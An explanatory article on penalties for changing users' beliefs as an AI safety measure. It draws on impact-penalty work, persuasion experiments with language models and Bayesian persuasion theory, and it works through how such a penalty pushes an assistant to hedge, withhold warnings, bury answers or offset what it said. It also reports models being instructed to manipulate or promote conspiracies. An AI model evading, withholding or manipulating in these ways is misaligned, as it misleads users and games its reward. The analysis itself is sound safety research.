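# Evasiveness, withholding and offsetting induced by penalties on belief change

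## What is a penalty on belief change?

A belief-change penalty is a term in an AI system's objective that penalizes the system for changing what people believe. It is subtracted from the system's task reward and grows with the distance between what people believe after the system acts and what they would have believed otherwise. Designers use it to discourage manipulation, but true and useful information changes beliefs too, so the penalty also applies when a system simply answers a question well. The system can then raise its score by being vague, staying silent, answering in a way nobody takes in, or undoing the effect of what it said.

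A penalty on belief change is one of several proposals called impact penalties, which are meant to make powerful AI systems safe without anyone having to list everything the systems should leave alone.

### Impact penalties

An instruction to an AI system usually names one goal and leaves out the rest of the world. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the example of a system whose goal is to filter spam: shutting down the entire internet would satisfy it. The standard remedy is to add exceptions to the goal (don't kill anyone, don't imprison anyone), but the list has to grow with the power of the system. They proposed to leave the goal crude and to charge the system for changing the world at all:

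U = u − λR

Here u is the task reward, R measures how much the system has changed the world, and λ is the penalty weight, the amount of task reward subtracted per unit of change. (Armstrong and Levinstein write μ for the weight.) When λ is zero, there is no penalty. When λ is very large, the penalty outweighs the task reward for almost every action, so the system has a strong incentive to do nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein devote a good part of their paper to getting useful work out of such a system.

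They also cap u but not R. Without the cap, a system that counts paperclips could offset the penalty for any amount of disruption by making enough paperclips. The cap means that a modest performance already earns nearly all the available reward, so further disruption would add almost nothing.

Defining R takes two decisions. The first is the baseline, the state from which to measure change. Armstrong and Levinstein chose an inaction baseline, the world in which nobody ever successfully turned the AI on. To make that world a real possibility, they imagine the switch-on signal passing through a wire with a tiny chance of interruption, and they compare the likely future if the signal arrives with the likely future if it does not. The state of the world before the system started would be a simpler baseline, but it would penalize the system for changes that it did not cause.

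The other decision is how to measure the distance between the actual state and the baseline. Everything a system does or fails to do rearranges particles, and the differences compound, so comparing the two states particle by particle would always find an enormous impact. Armstrong and Levinstein mainly suggested describing the world by a huge number of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They defined R as the largest gap, over all combinations of values for these quantities, between the probability of that combination with the AI on and its probability with the AI off. They also considered other measures, including how much evidence a future observer would need to work out whether the AI had ever run.

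A belief-change penalty keeps the formula but narrows R to one kind of quantity, people's beliefs. This makes R much easier to write down, but it removes the protection that came from measuring billions of unrelated things at once. A system could do great physical damage and incur no penalty, provided nobody's beliefs changed.

### Effects on what people believe

Most work on side effects has dealt with physical ones, such as a robot breaking a vase while crossing a room. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith extended the idea to knowledge and beliefs, first in a 2022 workshop paper, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, and then in *Epistemic Side Effects* (2023). They define an epistemic effect as a change that a sequence of actions causes in the knowledge or beliefs of agents, human or machine. It is a side effect if the actor's objective did not explicitly specify it.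 Because knowledge has to be true, a person can lose it without changing their mind. If someone secretly eats the cake in the fridge, a person who knew it was there still believes it is, but that belief is now false.

They distinguish three kinds of harmful effect:

- False beliefs. A system can spread misinformation, do something that observers misread, or covertly change the world so that old beliefs go out of date, as with the cake.
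- Ignorance. A robot moves objects to places their owner does not know about, or someone changes a password and the account holder can no longer get in.
- Harmful true beliefs. Bob thinks the mall is closed, and also thinks that it would be safe if it were open. In fact it is open and there is a pandemic. An assistant that truthfully tells Bob about the opening hours sends him out to be infected. Revealing a surprise party is a milder case.

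The mall example is evidence against the assumption that a system that tells only the truth can't harm anyone's beliefs. It also matters for any penalty on belief change, because Bob is harmed by learning one fact without the other, and learning both would have helped him as surely as learning neither.

Epistemic effects are also harder to notice than physical ones. McIlraith (2023), in a talk also titled *Epistemic Side Effects*, pointed out that people can see a broken vase and respond to it, but cannot inspect another person's beliefs.

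Klassen and his co-authors gave their robot, tested in a simulated kitchen, extra reward according to how well a human can be expected to do afterwards, rather than a penalty on belief change. A change in the human's beliefs affects this reward only through what the human then does, and they acknowledge that this gives no direct way to penalise false beliefs. A belief-change penalty penalises changes in belief directly, but it does not distinguish side effects from effects somebody asked for. When a user asks an assistant a question, the answer is meant to change the user's beliefs, and the penalty still applies.

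### Why charge for influence at all?

The appeal of penalizing belief change is mostly practical, since manipulation is hard to define in a form that a training process could use. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason. It contrasts this with rational persuasion, which supplies facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence and leaves the person free to weigh them. Most people would accept that distinction, but it is hard to apply to a transcript because it depends on intentions and on what happened in the listener's mind.

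Belief change can be measured with a slider. In nine experiments by Akbulut and her colleagues, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, people rated their view of a question from 0 to 100, then rated it again after talking to a model or, in the control group, reading information cards. The researchers called the resulting measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy because honest arguments may have produced part of the shift. They also found that the frequency of manipulative cues in a model's messages did not consistently predict how much people's views changed, so restricting manipulative tactics may leave much of a model's influence in place.

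Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) strengthen that worry in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. They had 1,035 people discuss everyday problems with GPT-4o and recorded their beliefs before and after. In some conditions, GPT-4o was following a hidden incentive, such as making the user more dependent on it. They then scored the conversations with existing tools for detecting manipulation and deception. Nearly all the scores were unrelated to the size of the belief shift, and the best, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.137. Language models that predicted the shift directly did better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. Shen and colleagues conclude that safety work should move from detecting tactics towards auditing "belief impact".

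Their figures also weaken the practical case, because influence, though easier to define than manipulation, may not be much easier to measure at scale. Belief change is easy to measure when a person marks their belief on a slider before and after. Training on millions of conversations would have to rely on predicted beliefs, and the predictions were typically off by 20 points or more on the 100-point scale (root-mean-square error), while the shifts had a standard deviation of about 22. A model that always guessed the average shift would have done almost as well.

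### Who has proposed or built one

An early example came from robotics and was unrelated to safety. In 2020 Audrey Wang, Rohan Chitnis and colleagues studied robot rewards that depend on a model of a human's belief, including one that encouraged the robot to keep the belief stable. A belief that stays the same while the facts change becomes wrong, and Klassen and colleagues, who describe this work, warn that a stable belief may be undesirable if the world is changing.

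The most developed version concerns preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) observed that a recommender with a long planning horizon has an incentive to change its users' tastes, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. They argued that a remedy needs a baseline and a measure of distance from it, as Armstrong and Levinstein's R did. For the baseline they defined "safe shifts", changes in preference that a designer is prepared to trust. They used two, no change from the user's initial preferences and the drift that would occur if the user saw random recommendations, as a rough stand-in for having no recommender at all. The distance measures how much less engaging the chosen items would have been to the user if their preferences had followed the safe shift. It is large if the recommender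 has changed someone's tastes so much that the items it now shows would have bored them before.

Carroll and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated users whose preferences were known exactly. Reinforcement learning without the penalty moved all the users' preferences towards one region of preference space and earned an engagement score of 7.49. With the penalty, engagement fell to 5.28, while the score judged by users' initial preferences rose from −0.08 to 6.21 and the score judged by their natural drift rose from −1.09 to 4.57. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, although it is nearly 30 per cent. The experiment shows that this type of penalty can limit how much a recommender changes its users' preferences, at least in a simulation designed to include an incentive for manipulation. It could not show how the penalty affects a system whose job is to inform, because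 a recommender only picks items and gives no answers that it could weaken. The researchers did recognise one danger of this sort, and wrote that nobody should want a system that actively tries to keep preferences static.

The idea is still in use for recommenders. In *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) give a platform an objective that rewards agreement between recommendations and opinions, as a proxy for engagement, and subtracts several costs, including the weighted squared distance between users' opinions and the point where those opinions would settle without any recommendations. This cost is a belief-change penalty with something close to an inaction baseline. They prove that the system is stable if the weights on this cost and on polarisation are large enough relative to the weight on engagement. If the weight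 on engagement is too large, opinions can grow without bound. The result is purely mathematical. *Local Certificate Repair for Asynchronous Controller Updates in Recommender Systems* (November 2026) also penalises deviation from the uncontrolled equilibrium, in a setting where several operators share control of the recommendations.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) make a broader proposal in *Constructive Alignment*, which treats alignment as the problem of governing how AI systems shape human preferences over time. Among other things, they want changes in preferences to be limited to guard against manipulation and endorsed by the person on reflection. They do not aim to keep preferences fixed, because they think people form preferences through interaction.

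No published training run from 2025 or 2026 appears to penalize a language model based only on how much a user's beliefs change. The nearest case is *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, in which Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) examine a measure called "deceptive regret", the average amount a listener's beliefs move with each utterance. It correlated well with human ratings of deception (0.738), but they criticize it for treating a step towards the truth the same as a step away from it. Their own measure, belief misalignment, measures how much farther from the truth the listener ends up, and it correlated slightly better (0.788). They trained a model with a penalty based on belief misalignment instead.

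### Measuring a change of belief

Stating the charge exactly requires a distance between two beliefs. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. If p is what a person believed before and q is what the person believes now, then

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) ln( q(x) / p(x) )

where the sum runs over the possibilities x. For each possibility, one takes the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has grown or shrunk, and then averages these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights. The result is zero if nothing has changed and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The order matters: KL(q ‖ p) and KL(p ‖ q) are generally different numbers, so a designer has to pick one and stay with it.

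Developers already routinely use a different KL penalty when training language models. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) explains that they often subtract from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence between the model's current distribution over text and the original model's, to preserve fluency and diversity. This penalty measures change in the model's distribution over text rather than in anyone's beliefs, so a model can stay very close to the original and still completely change a reader's mind.

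### An example with two medicines

The following case is illustrative, and its numbers come from no experiment. A user asks an assistant whether two medicines interact dangerously, and at the outset gives this a probability of 0.2. They do interact, and the assistant knows it. A plain answer would raise the user's probability to 0.95. The baseline is the belief the user would have held without the answer, 0.2, so the change is

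0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.2) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.8) ≈ 1.48 − 0.14 = 1.34 nats.

A grader assigns the task reward based only on the text of the reply, without seeing how the user interpreted it. The grader gives 1 for a plain answer, 0.6 for a hedged one and 0 for a refusal. The plain answer is best without a penalty, but a penalty reduces its value to 1 − 1.34λ, which gives the assistant an incentive to look for a reply with a smaller penalty.

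A penalty on belief change can cause four failures. The assistant may hedge, making its answer vaguer than the evidence warrants so that the user's belief moves less. It may withhold, leaving out the danger or refusing to reply, so that the belief does not move at all. It may write a plain answer in a form the user will not read or take in, which earns the grader's full reward while the belief stays near 0.2. Or it may offset, telling the user about the danger and then acting to push the belief back down, so that there is little change left to penalize.

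## Does the charge fall on manipulation or on information?

In the example of the two medicines, the charge for a plain answer depends only on the probability the user assigns to a dangerous interaction before and after the answer. It doesn't depend on whether the medicines really interact, or on how the assistant changed the user's mind. Suppose they don't interact, and an assistant built to sell a rival product invents an alarming story that moves the same user from 0.2 to 0.95. The charge for this lie is 1.34 nats, the same as for the plain answer, because both move the user equally far.

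### The most mistaken users cost the most

The charge does vary with the user's starting point. If the medicines interact and a plain answer always leaves the user at 0.95, the charges are:

| User's probability before the answer | Charge for moving it to 0.95 (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.65 |
| 0.2 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 |

For the user who starts at 0.8 and is already nearly right, the sum is

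0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.8) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.2) ≈ 0.163 − 0.069 = 0.09 nats,

so correcting the user who starts at 0.2 costs about 14 times as much. There is no ceiling either. As the starting probability approaches zero, the charge grows without limit, and the user who is surest that the medicines are safe, and who most needs the warning, is the most expensive one to warn.

The same pattern holds for measures other than KL divergence. Reversing the order of the two beliefs in the formula gives 1.91 and 0.14 nats, still a ratio of about 14. The squared difference between the probabilities gives a ratio of 25, and the plain difference gives a ratio of 5. Correcting a belief means moving it from its old value to the truth, so any penalty that grows with the distance moved will be higher for people who start further from the truth.

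A lie can incur a smaller charge than the truth. In the original case, the medicines interact, but the user gives this a probability of only 0.2. If the assistant falsely says that there is no danger and the user's probability falls to 0.05, the charge is 0.09 nats, compared with 1.34 for the truth. The charge for the lie is small because the user already thought an interaction was unlikely. A grader who knows the pharmacology would give the lie no task reward. But if the grader doesn't know it, or scores how satisfied the user seems, the lie may earn task reward as well as the smaller charge.

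In an exact sense, the charge falls on information. A standard way to score forecasters is by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. If an assistant leaves its users well calibrated, so that claims they now give a probability of 0.95 are true 95% of the time, then KL(q ‖ p) equals the average improvement in their scores, because both are the average of ln(q/p) under the new probabilities. The charge on such an honest assistant is therefore proportional to how much it teaches. For a liar, the charge doesn't match the change in score. The invented story about the medicines incurs the same 1.34-nat charge but lowers the user's score by 2.77.

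### What changes people's minds

How far a penalty would fall on information depends on what changes people's minds when they talk to language models. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments on this question with 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models for up to ten turns, and rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a set position and randomly assigned them one of eight prompts. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, while others asked for a particular technique, such as storytelling, appeals to the person's moral values, or facts and evidence. The researchers then used language models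 to extract and check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and compared a sample of the results with professional fact-checkers' judgments.

The prompt asking for facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.60 points relative to a control group, 27 per cent more than the basic prompt's 8.34. Moral appeals and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing, did worse than the basic prompt. Across the prompts, each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear from persuasive AI, added less than one point. A belief-change penalty on these conversations would therefore have been heaviest where the model supplied the most facts.

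"Facts" here means checkable claims, and many of them were false. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were rated accurate, but the methods that raised persuasion tended to lower that share. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was prompted for facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other prompts. For open models, selecting the replies that a second model predicted would be most persuasive raised persuasion by 2.32 points and cut the accurate share by 2.22 percentage points. A penalty on belief change would work against these methods, and would suppress some false claims along with accurate ones.

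In the most persuasive conditions, a conversation contained 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate. The overall averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0 per cent. That is about 15.5 accurate and 6.6 inaccurate claims in the most persuasive conversations, against 4.7 and 0.9 in an average one. As a rough estimate, a penalty that moved a model from the most persuasive level to the average would remove about six inaccurate claims and eleven accurate ones per conversation. Inaccuracy doesn't seem to have made the claims more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims and was no more persuasive.

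Two features of these experiments limit how far their results apply to an ordinary assistant. The models were instructed to persuade, whereas most people who ask a chatbot a question want to be informed. The link between claims and persuasion is also partly correlational. Prompts were assigned at random, but a prompt that asks for evidence changes the tone and structure of a reply as well as the number of claims in it. Across prompts, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

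### Taking the facts away

A later experiment bears on both problems. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) varied conversations in which GPT-4 argues people out of conspiracy theories, removing one element at a time. The 1,290 American participants each described a theory they believed and rated their confidence in it, which averaged 82 out of 100. The standard conversation lowered this by 10.9 points. When the researchers told the model to inform people instead of persuading them, confidence fell by 11.6 points, so the effect did not depend on an instruction to persuade. When they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, confidence fell by only 3.8 points.

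In this last version, the model still said that the theory was false, but it used stories, analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking people to think of the victims of the events. A penalty proportional to the average shift in points would be about three times as large for the model that informed as for the model that appealed to emotion. A KL penalty would also be largest for correcting people like these participants, who held confident beliefs in mostly dubious theories.

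The experiment could not reliably detect differences between versions smaller than about six or seven points, so an intention to persuade may still add something. The instruction to avoid facts also removed several things at once, including sources, precise figures and logical argument. But Costello and colleagues randomly assigned the versions, so the result is much harder to explain away than a correlation between claims and persuasion.

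It is less clear whether the number of facts or their relevance matters. In the same experiment, a model told to be brief used about half as many words and a third fewer claims, but its effect did not detectably weaken. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found more support for quantity. They compared AI systems with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and the AI remained 4.1 points more persuasive even after the debaters had practised against it. When the researchers limited the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, its factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation and its advantage disappeared.

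They offer several possible reasons why the number of claims predicts persuasion. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. This last possibility makes it harder to separate information from manipulation, because someone swayed by the length of a list has not weighed its contents, and a system could exploit that habit using only true statements. Much of the belief change that comes from facts is probably good reasoning, but some may not be, and the penalty applies to all of it.

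### Arguing for a falsehood

A penalty on belief change would mostly penalize truth if people resisted false arguments much better than true ones, but it might work quite well against deception if they resisted true ones better. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 1,092 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a version of GPT-4o, with its safeguards removed, that argued for or against the theory. Fact-checks across the project rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

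Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, and the difference in size was well within chance. Participants rated the misleading model's arguments slightly stronger and said it gave them more new information. A penalty on the size of the average shift would have been almost the same for both models.

A KL penalty might even have been harder on the model that was correcting people. Sixteen per cent of the participants who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. KL divergence grows faster than the size of the shift. Starting from 0.55, a fall of 10 points gives a divergence of 0.02 nats and a fall of 40 points gives 0.35, about 17 times as much. Costello and colleagues did not calculate the shifts in nats, so this is an inference from the spread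 of their results.

Repeating the comparison with an ordinary GPT-4o gave similar results. In a later experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 also moved people in both directions, while GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theories and often argued against them. In that case, the model's unwillingness to promote the theories protected listeners, who had little protection of their own. In the debating experiments, too, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

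### Measuring tactics apart from effects

The Google DeepMind experiments on manipulation measure belief change and manipulative tactics separately. Akbulut and colleagues use *efficacy* for whether people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to a model, and *propensity* for how often the model uses manipulative tactics. They counted eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, and making people doubt their own perceptions. The two measures reflect two kinds of harm. Outcome harm occurs when people end up with beliefs or choices that are bad for them. Process harm occurs whenever somebody tries to bypass a person's reasoning, even if the attempt fails.

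Some participants talked to a Gemini model that had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to one that also had a covert goal but had no such instructions and was told not to deceive. The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the conversations about public policy, where 30.3 per cent of the first model's replies contained at least one, compared with 8.8 per cent of the second's. Yet the two models did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views on policy. In the other two domains, the instructions sometimes made a difference. The model told to manipulate strengthened more people's existing beliefs about investments and reversed more people's preferences between dietary supplements.

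A belief-change penalty depends only on the part of efficacy that concerns beliefs. In the policy conversations, it would have penalized the two models roughly equally, although one manipulated people over three times as often. It would also not have penalized manipulative tactics that failed. Appeals to fear and guilt might even have reduced the penalty, since they were correlated with less movement towards the position the model was arguing for. They would have that effect if they caused people to keep their existing views, but this remains speculative because the researchers found only correlations and did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

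A penalty on belief change also misses changes in behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues also gave people the chance to act, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment for the study. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more likely than the others to make such commitments, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often. This shows that measured beliefs can be a poor guide to what people will do, which is often what a manipulator cares about. But countries differ in many ways, and the result doesn't show that the model moved anybody to act without changing their mind.

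### The case for charging by effect

A penalty on belief change spares designers from having to define manipulation, but the best argument for it is that it also covers tactics nobody has listed. Training that penalizes eight known tactics gives a model an incentive to find a ninth. The penalty on belief change applies to that ninth tactic before anyone has noticed it. As Shen and colleagues point out, subtle steering can change a belief substantially without setting off any existing manipulation detector.

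The conspiracy experiments show what a list of tactics, or a fact-checker, would miss. When the researchers told GPT-4o to argue only with accurate claims, a rule about means rather than effects, the increase in belief when it promoted conspiracy theories fell to 4.6 points, while the decrease when it argued against them stayed at about 11. The model could still select suggestive facts, leave out their context and place them side by side so that they implied something false, a practice known as paltering. Even without that instruction, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by more than 10 points. Somebody checking each statement separately would find little wrong with such a conversation, but a measure of what the listener ended up believing would detect its effect.

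Supporters of the penalty can also accept that it will sometimes punish harmless influence. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty on recommender systems will penalize some safe policies, because no list of safe preference changes will be complete. They suggest that shifts far outside the safe range should prompt further investigation. The measure can be less accurate for this purpose than for training. If it flags a very good teacher as well as a con artist, it is still useful when a person then reads the transcript. In training, the score shapes the system directly, without that review.

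A defender might reply that the penalty doesn't have to distinguish good influence from bad, because the task reward can. A reply that earns task reward r and changes beliefs by D nats scores better than saying nothing only when r is greater than λD. Influence that earns no task reward fails this test at any positive λ. If an assistant tends to slip political opinions into its cooking advice and the grader rewards only the recipe, even a small penalty discourages the opinions while leaving most of its useful answers unchanged. The argument is a good one for accidental influence of this sort.

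Deliberate manipulation is a harder case because a system has an incentive to manipulate people when doing so increases its reward. Imagine a sales assistant that earns a task reward of 0.5 by pitching a product until the customer's probability that it is worth buying rises from 0.5 to 0.7. That shift measures 0.08 nats, so the pitch earns about 6 units of reward per nat. The plain warning about the two medicines earns 1 unit for 1.34 nats, or about 0.75 per nat. At λ = 1, the pitch still has a net reward of 0.42, while the warning has a net reward of −0.34. A designer would have to raise λ above 6 to make the pitch's net reward negative, but the warning's net reward turns negative once λ exceeds about 0.75.

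## Why does the charge make answers vague?

The plain warning about the two medicines has a negative net reward once λ exceeds about 0.75, but an assistant that can choose its words would stop giving it well before then. It could hedge, for example by replying that some medicines of this type can interact and that the user may want to check. Suppose this leaves the user's probability at 0.5. The charge is then

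0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.2) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.8) ≈ 0.46 − 0.24 = 0.22 nats,

about a sixth of the charge for the plain answer. The grader gives the hedged reply 0.6, so its net reward is 0.6 − 0.22λ, compared with 1 − 1.34λ for the plain answer and 0 for a refusal.

| λ | Plain answer | Hedged answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.34 | 0.38 | 0 |
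| 3 | −3.02 | −0.07 | 0 |

The plain and hedged answers score equally when 0.4 = 1.12λ, so the plain answer is best only while λ is below about 0.36. The hedged answer is then best until λ reaches about 2.7 (0.6 divided by 0.22). Above that, refusing is best. When λ is between 0.36 and 0.75, the plain answer still scores better than refusing, but the assistant hedges because the hedged answer scores better than both.

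The exact thresholds depend on the grader. If the grader gave the hedged answer only 0.4, that answer would be best between about 0.54 and 1.79. This range disappears only if the grade falls below about 0.17, the ratio of the hedge's charge to the plain answer's.

### The first step costs almost nothing

Hedging is cheap because KL divergence grows slowly at first. If a user started at p and has reached q, the charge for each further small step is proportional to

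ln( q / (1 − q) ) − ln( p / (1 − p) ),

the difference between the log-odds of the two beliefs. At the start this is zero. Once the user who began at 0.2 has reached 0.5, another percentage point costs about 0.014 nats, and at 0.95 it costs about 0.043. The hedged answer therefore moves the user 40 per cent of the way from 0.2 to 0.95 for 17 per cent of the charge.

An assistant that could write replies of every strength would become vaguer gradually. Suppose the grader's reward rises linearly from 0 for a reply that leaves the user's belief at 0.2 to 1 for a reply that moves it to 0.95. The plain answer is then best up to a λ of about 0.31. Above that, the best reply moves the belief to 0.78 at λ = 0.5, 0.49 at λ = 1, 0.33 at λ = 2, and 0.25 at λ = 5. The assistant never refuses outright, because a very small change in belief earns some reward and incurs almost no penalty. In the original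 example, refusal is best at high λ partly because the assistant has no weaker hedge available.

### Signals, posteriors and a curve

So far the assistant has chosen one reply to one question, but training shapes its whole pattern of replies, including what it writes when two medicines are safe together. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) presents an economic theory of how to choose such a pattern. In it, a sender wants to influence a receiver's decision and can choose only what information the receiver gets.

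The sender chooses a signal, which is a rule that sets how likely each message is in each possible state of the world. For example, an assistant might reply "dangerous" for 95 per cent of the pairs that interact and 1.25 per cent of those that don't, and "safe" for the rest. A user who knows this rule and initially puts the probability of an interaction at 0.2 can use Bayes' theorem to update it to 0.95 after "dangerous" or 0.0125 after "safe". These updated beliefs are called posteriors.

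The user will hear "dangerous" a fifth of the time and "safe" four-fifths of the time, so their average belief afterwards is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.0125 = 0.2, the same as their prior. The average always equals the prior for a receiver who reasons correctly, since nobody can expect to change their mind in a particular direction. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse, that any set of posteriors that averages to the prior can be produced by some signal. The sender can therefore choose posteriors directly instead of messages.

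The last step is to find the best signal from a graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief. If a signal produces two posteriors, the straight line joining the corresponding points on the payoff curve gives the sender's average payoff at the prior. The best signal is the one whose line is highest at the prior. Repeating this for every prior gives the smallest concave function that lies on or above the curve, a procedure called concavification. If the payoff curve is concave (bends downwards everywhere), no line between two of its points can rise above it, so the sender does best by revealing nothing. If it bends upwards everywhere, full disclosure is best.

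Their main example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both start with a probability of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if hers reaches 0.5. Under full disclosure, she would convict 30 per cent of defendants. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or above, so the best line runs from a belief of 0 to a belief of 0.5 and has a height of 0.6 at the prior. The prosecutor can reach this payoff with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60 per cent of defendants, even though she knows what the prosecutor is doing.

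### Putting a price on information

In that model information is free. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013), in *Costly Persuasion*, make the sender pay in proportion to how much uncertainty the signal is expected to remove. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x),

which is zero for a certain belief and largest when all possibilities are equally likely. The method still works with this cost. One lowers each point on the payoff curve by the cost of reaching that belief and then concavifies as before.

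This cost is closely related to a belief-change penalty. Write p for the prior, q for the posterior and E for the average over all the messages the receiver might get. Then

E[ KL(q ‖ p) ] = E[ Σ q ln q ] − E[ Σ q ln p ] = H(p) − E[ H(q) ].

The second equality holds because the average of q is p. The expected KL divergence therefore equals the expected fall in entropy, when measured from the receiver's own prior. This quantity is the mutual information between the state and the message, and Le Treust and Tomala (2017), in *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, interpret Gentzkow and Kamenica's cost this way. For the assistant with the 95 per cent rule, both calculations give 0.41 nats.

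The KL charge equals the user's loss of entropy only on average. The hedge that moves a user from 0.2 to 0.5 raises their entropy by 0.19 nats, yet its KL charge is 0.22 nats. If a designer charged for the entropy lost in each reply instead, this hedge would have a negative charge, so the assistant would be rewarded for making the user less certain.

Gentzkow and Kamenica rework the prosecutor example with a price k on each unit of entropy removed:

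| Price k | Belief in guilt after a report of innocence | Belief in guilt after a report of guilt | Defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 43% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0% |

At k = 2 the investigation is noisier, pointing to guilt for 72 per cent of guilty defendants and 31 per cent of innocent ones. At k = 10 the prosecutor does best with an investigation that reveals nothing. At k = 2 a report of guilt still raises the judge's probability of guilt to exactly 0.5, because the prosecutor would gain nothing from a lower figure. A report of innocence, which was proof without the charge, now leaves a 15 per cent chance of guilt, because the prosecutor has no use for proof of innocence and won't accept a charge to provide it. If an assistant behaves in the same way, it will stay precise where the grader insists on precision and become vague elsewhere.

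A limit on information has much the same effect as a penalty. In Le Treust and Tomala's example, a firm presents many projects to investors, half of them good, and the investors approve a project only if they think it is at least 7/8 likely to be good. With perfect communication, the firm can get 57 per cent of its projects approved, and the investors know that all the rejected ones are bad. If the firm's channel garbles a quarter of its messages, approvals fall to 30 per cent, and a rejected project still has a 34 per cent chance of being good. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026) analyses a sender who has a second instrument besides information. As the penalty on information grows, the low posterior rises, but the high posterior also falls, and the sender relies more on the other instrument.

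The direction of the effect does not depend on the reward. Suppose that at a price k₁ the best policy earns task reward B₁ and conveys C₁ nats on average, and that at a higher price k₂ the best policy earns B₂ and conveys C₂. Each policy must do at least as well as the other at its own price:

B₁ − k₁C₁ ≥ B₂ − k₁C₂ and B₂ − k₂C₂ ≥ B₁ − k₂C₁.

Adding these inequalities gives (k₂ − k₁)(C₁ − C₂) ≥ 0, so C₂ cannot be larger than C₁. Raising the penalty weight therefore never increases the average amount of belief change, whatever the grader rewards and whatever replies are available.

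### Does the listener lose?

Gentzkow and Kamenica show that whether a receiver is worse off with less information depends on the sender. If the two have the same interests, a higher penalty on belief change must hurt the receiver, because the sender was already choosing what was best for both. The judge, by contrast, loses nothing, because the prosecutor never gives her enough evidence to do better than she would by acquitting everyone. She reaches the right verdict 70 per cent of the time at all three penalty levels, the same as if she acquitted everyone.

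The receiver can even gain from the penalty. Gentzkow and Kamenica construct a case with two separate questions, in which the receiver cares mostly about the first. Without a penalty, the sender reveals everything about the second question and nothing about the first. A small penalty leads the sender to reveal something about the first, which leaves the receiver better off. They built the case to prove that such a gain is possible, and its payoffs are intricate, so it doesn't give a reason to expect one in practice. An assistant trained to be useful is closer to the case of shared interests, where the penalty hurts the user, though users have less to lose the more the assistant resembles the prosecutor.

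### How an assistant differs from the prosecutor

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender commits to a signal before learning the facts, and that the receiver knows which signal it is and sees the result undistorted. They defend this assumption for particular settings, such as American prosecutions, where the law obliges prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused, and medical research, where researchers must register a trial's design before it starts. They also prove that a sender can never gain more without commitment than with it.

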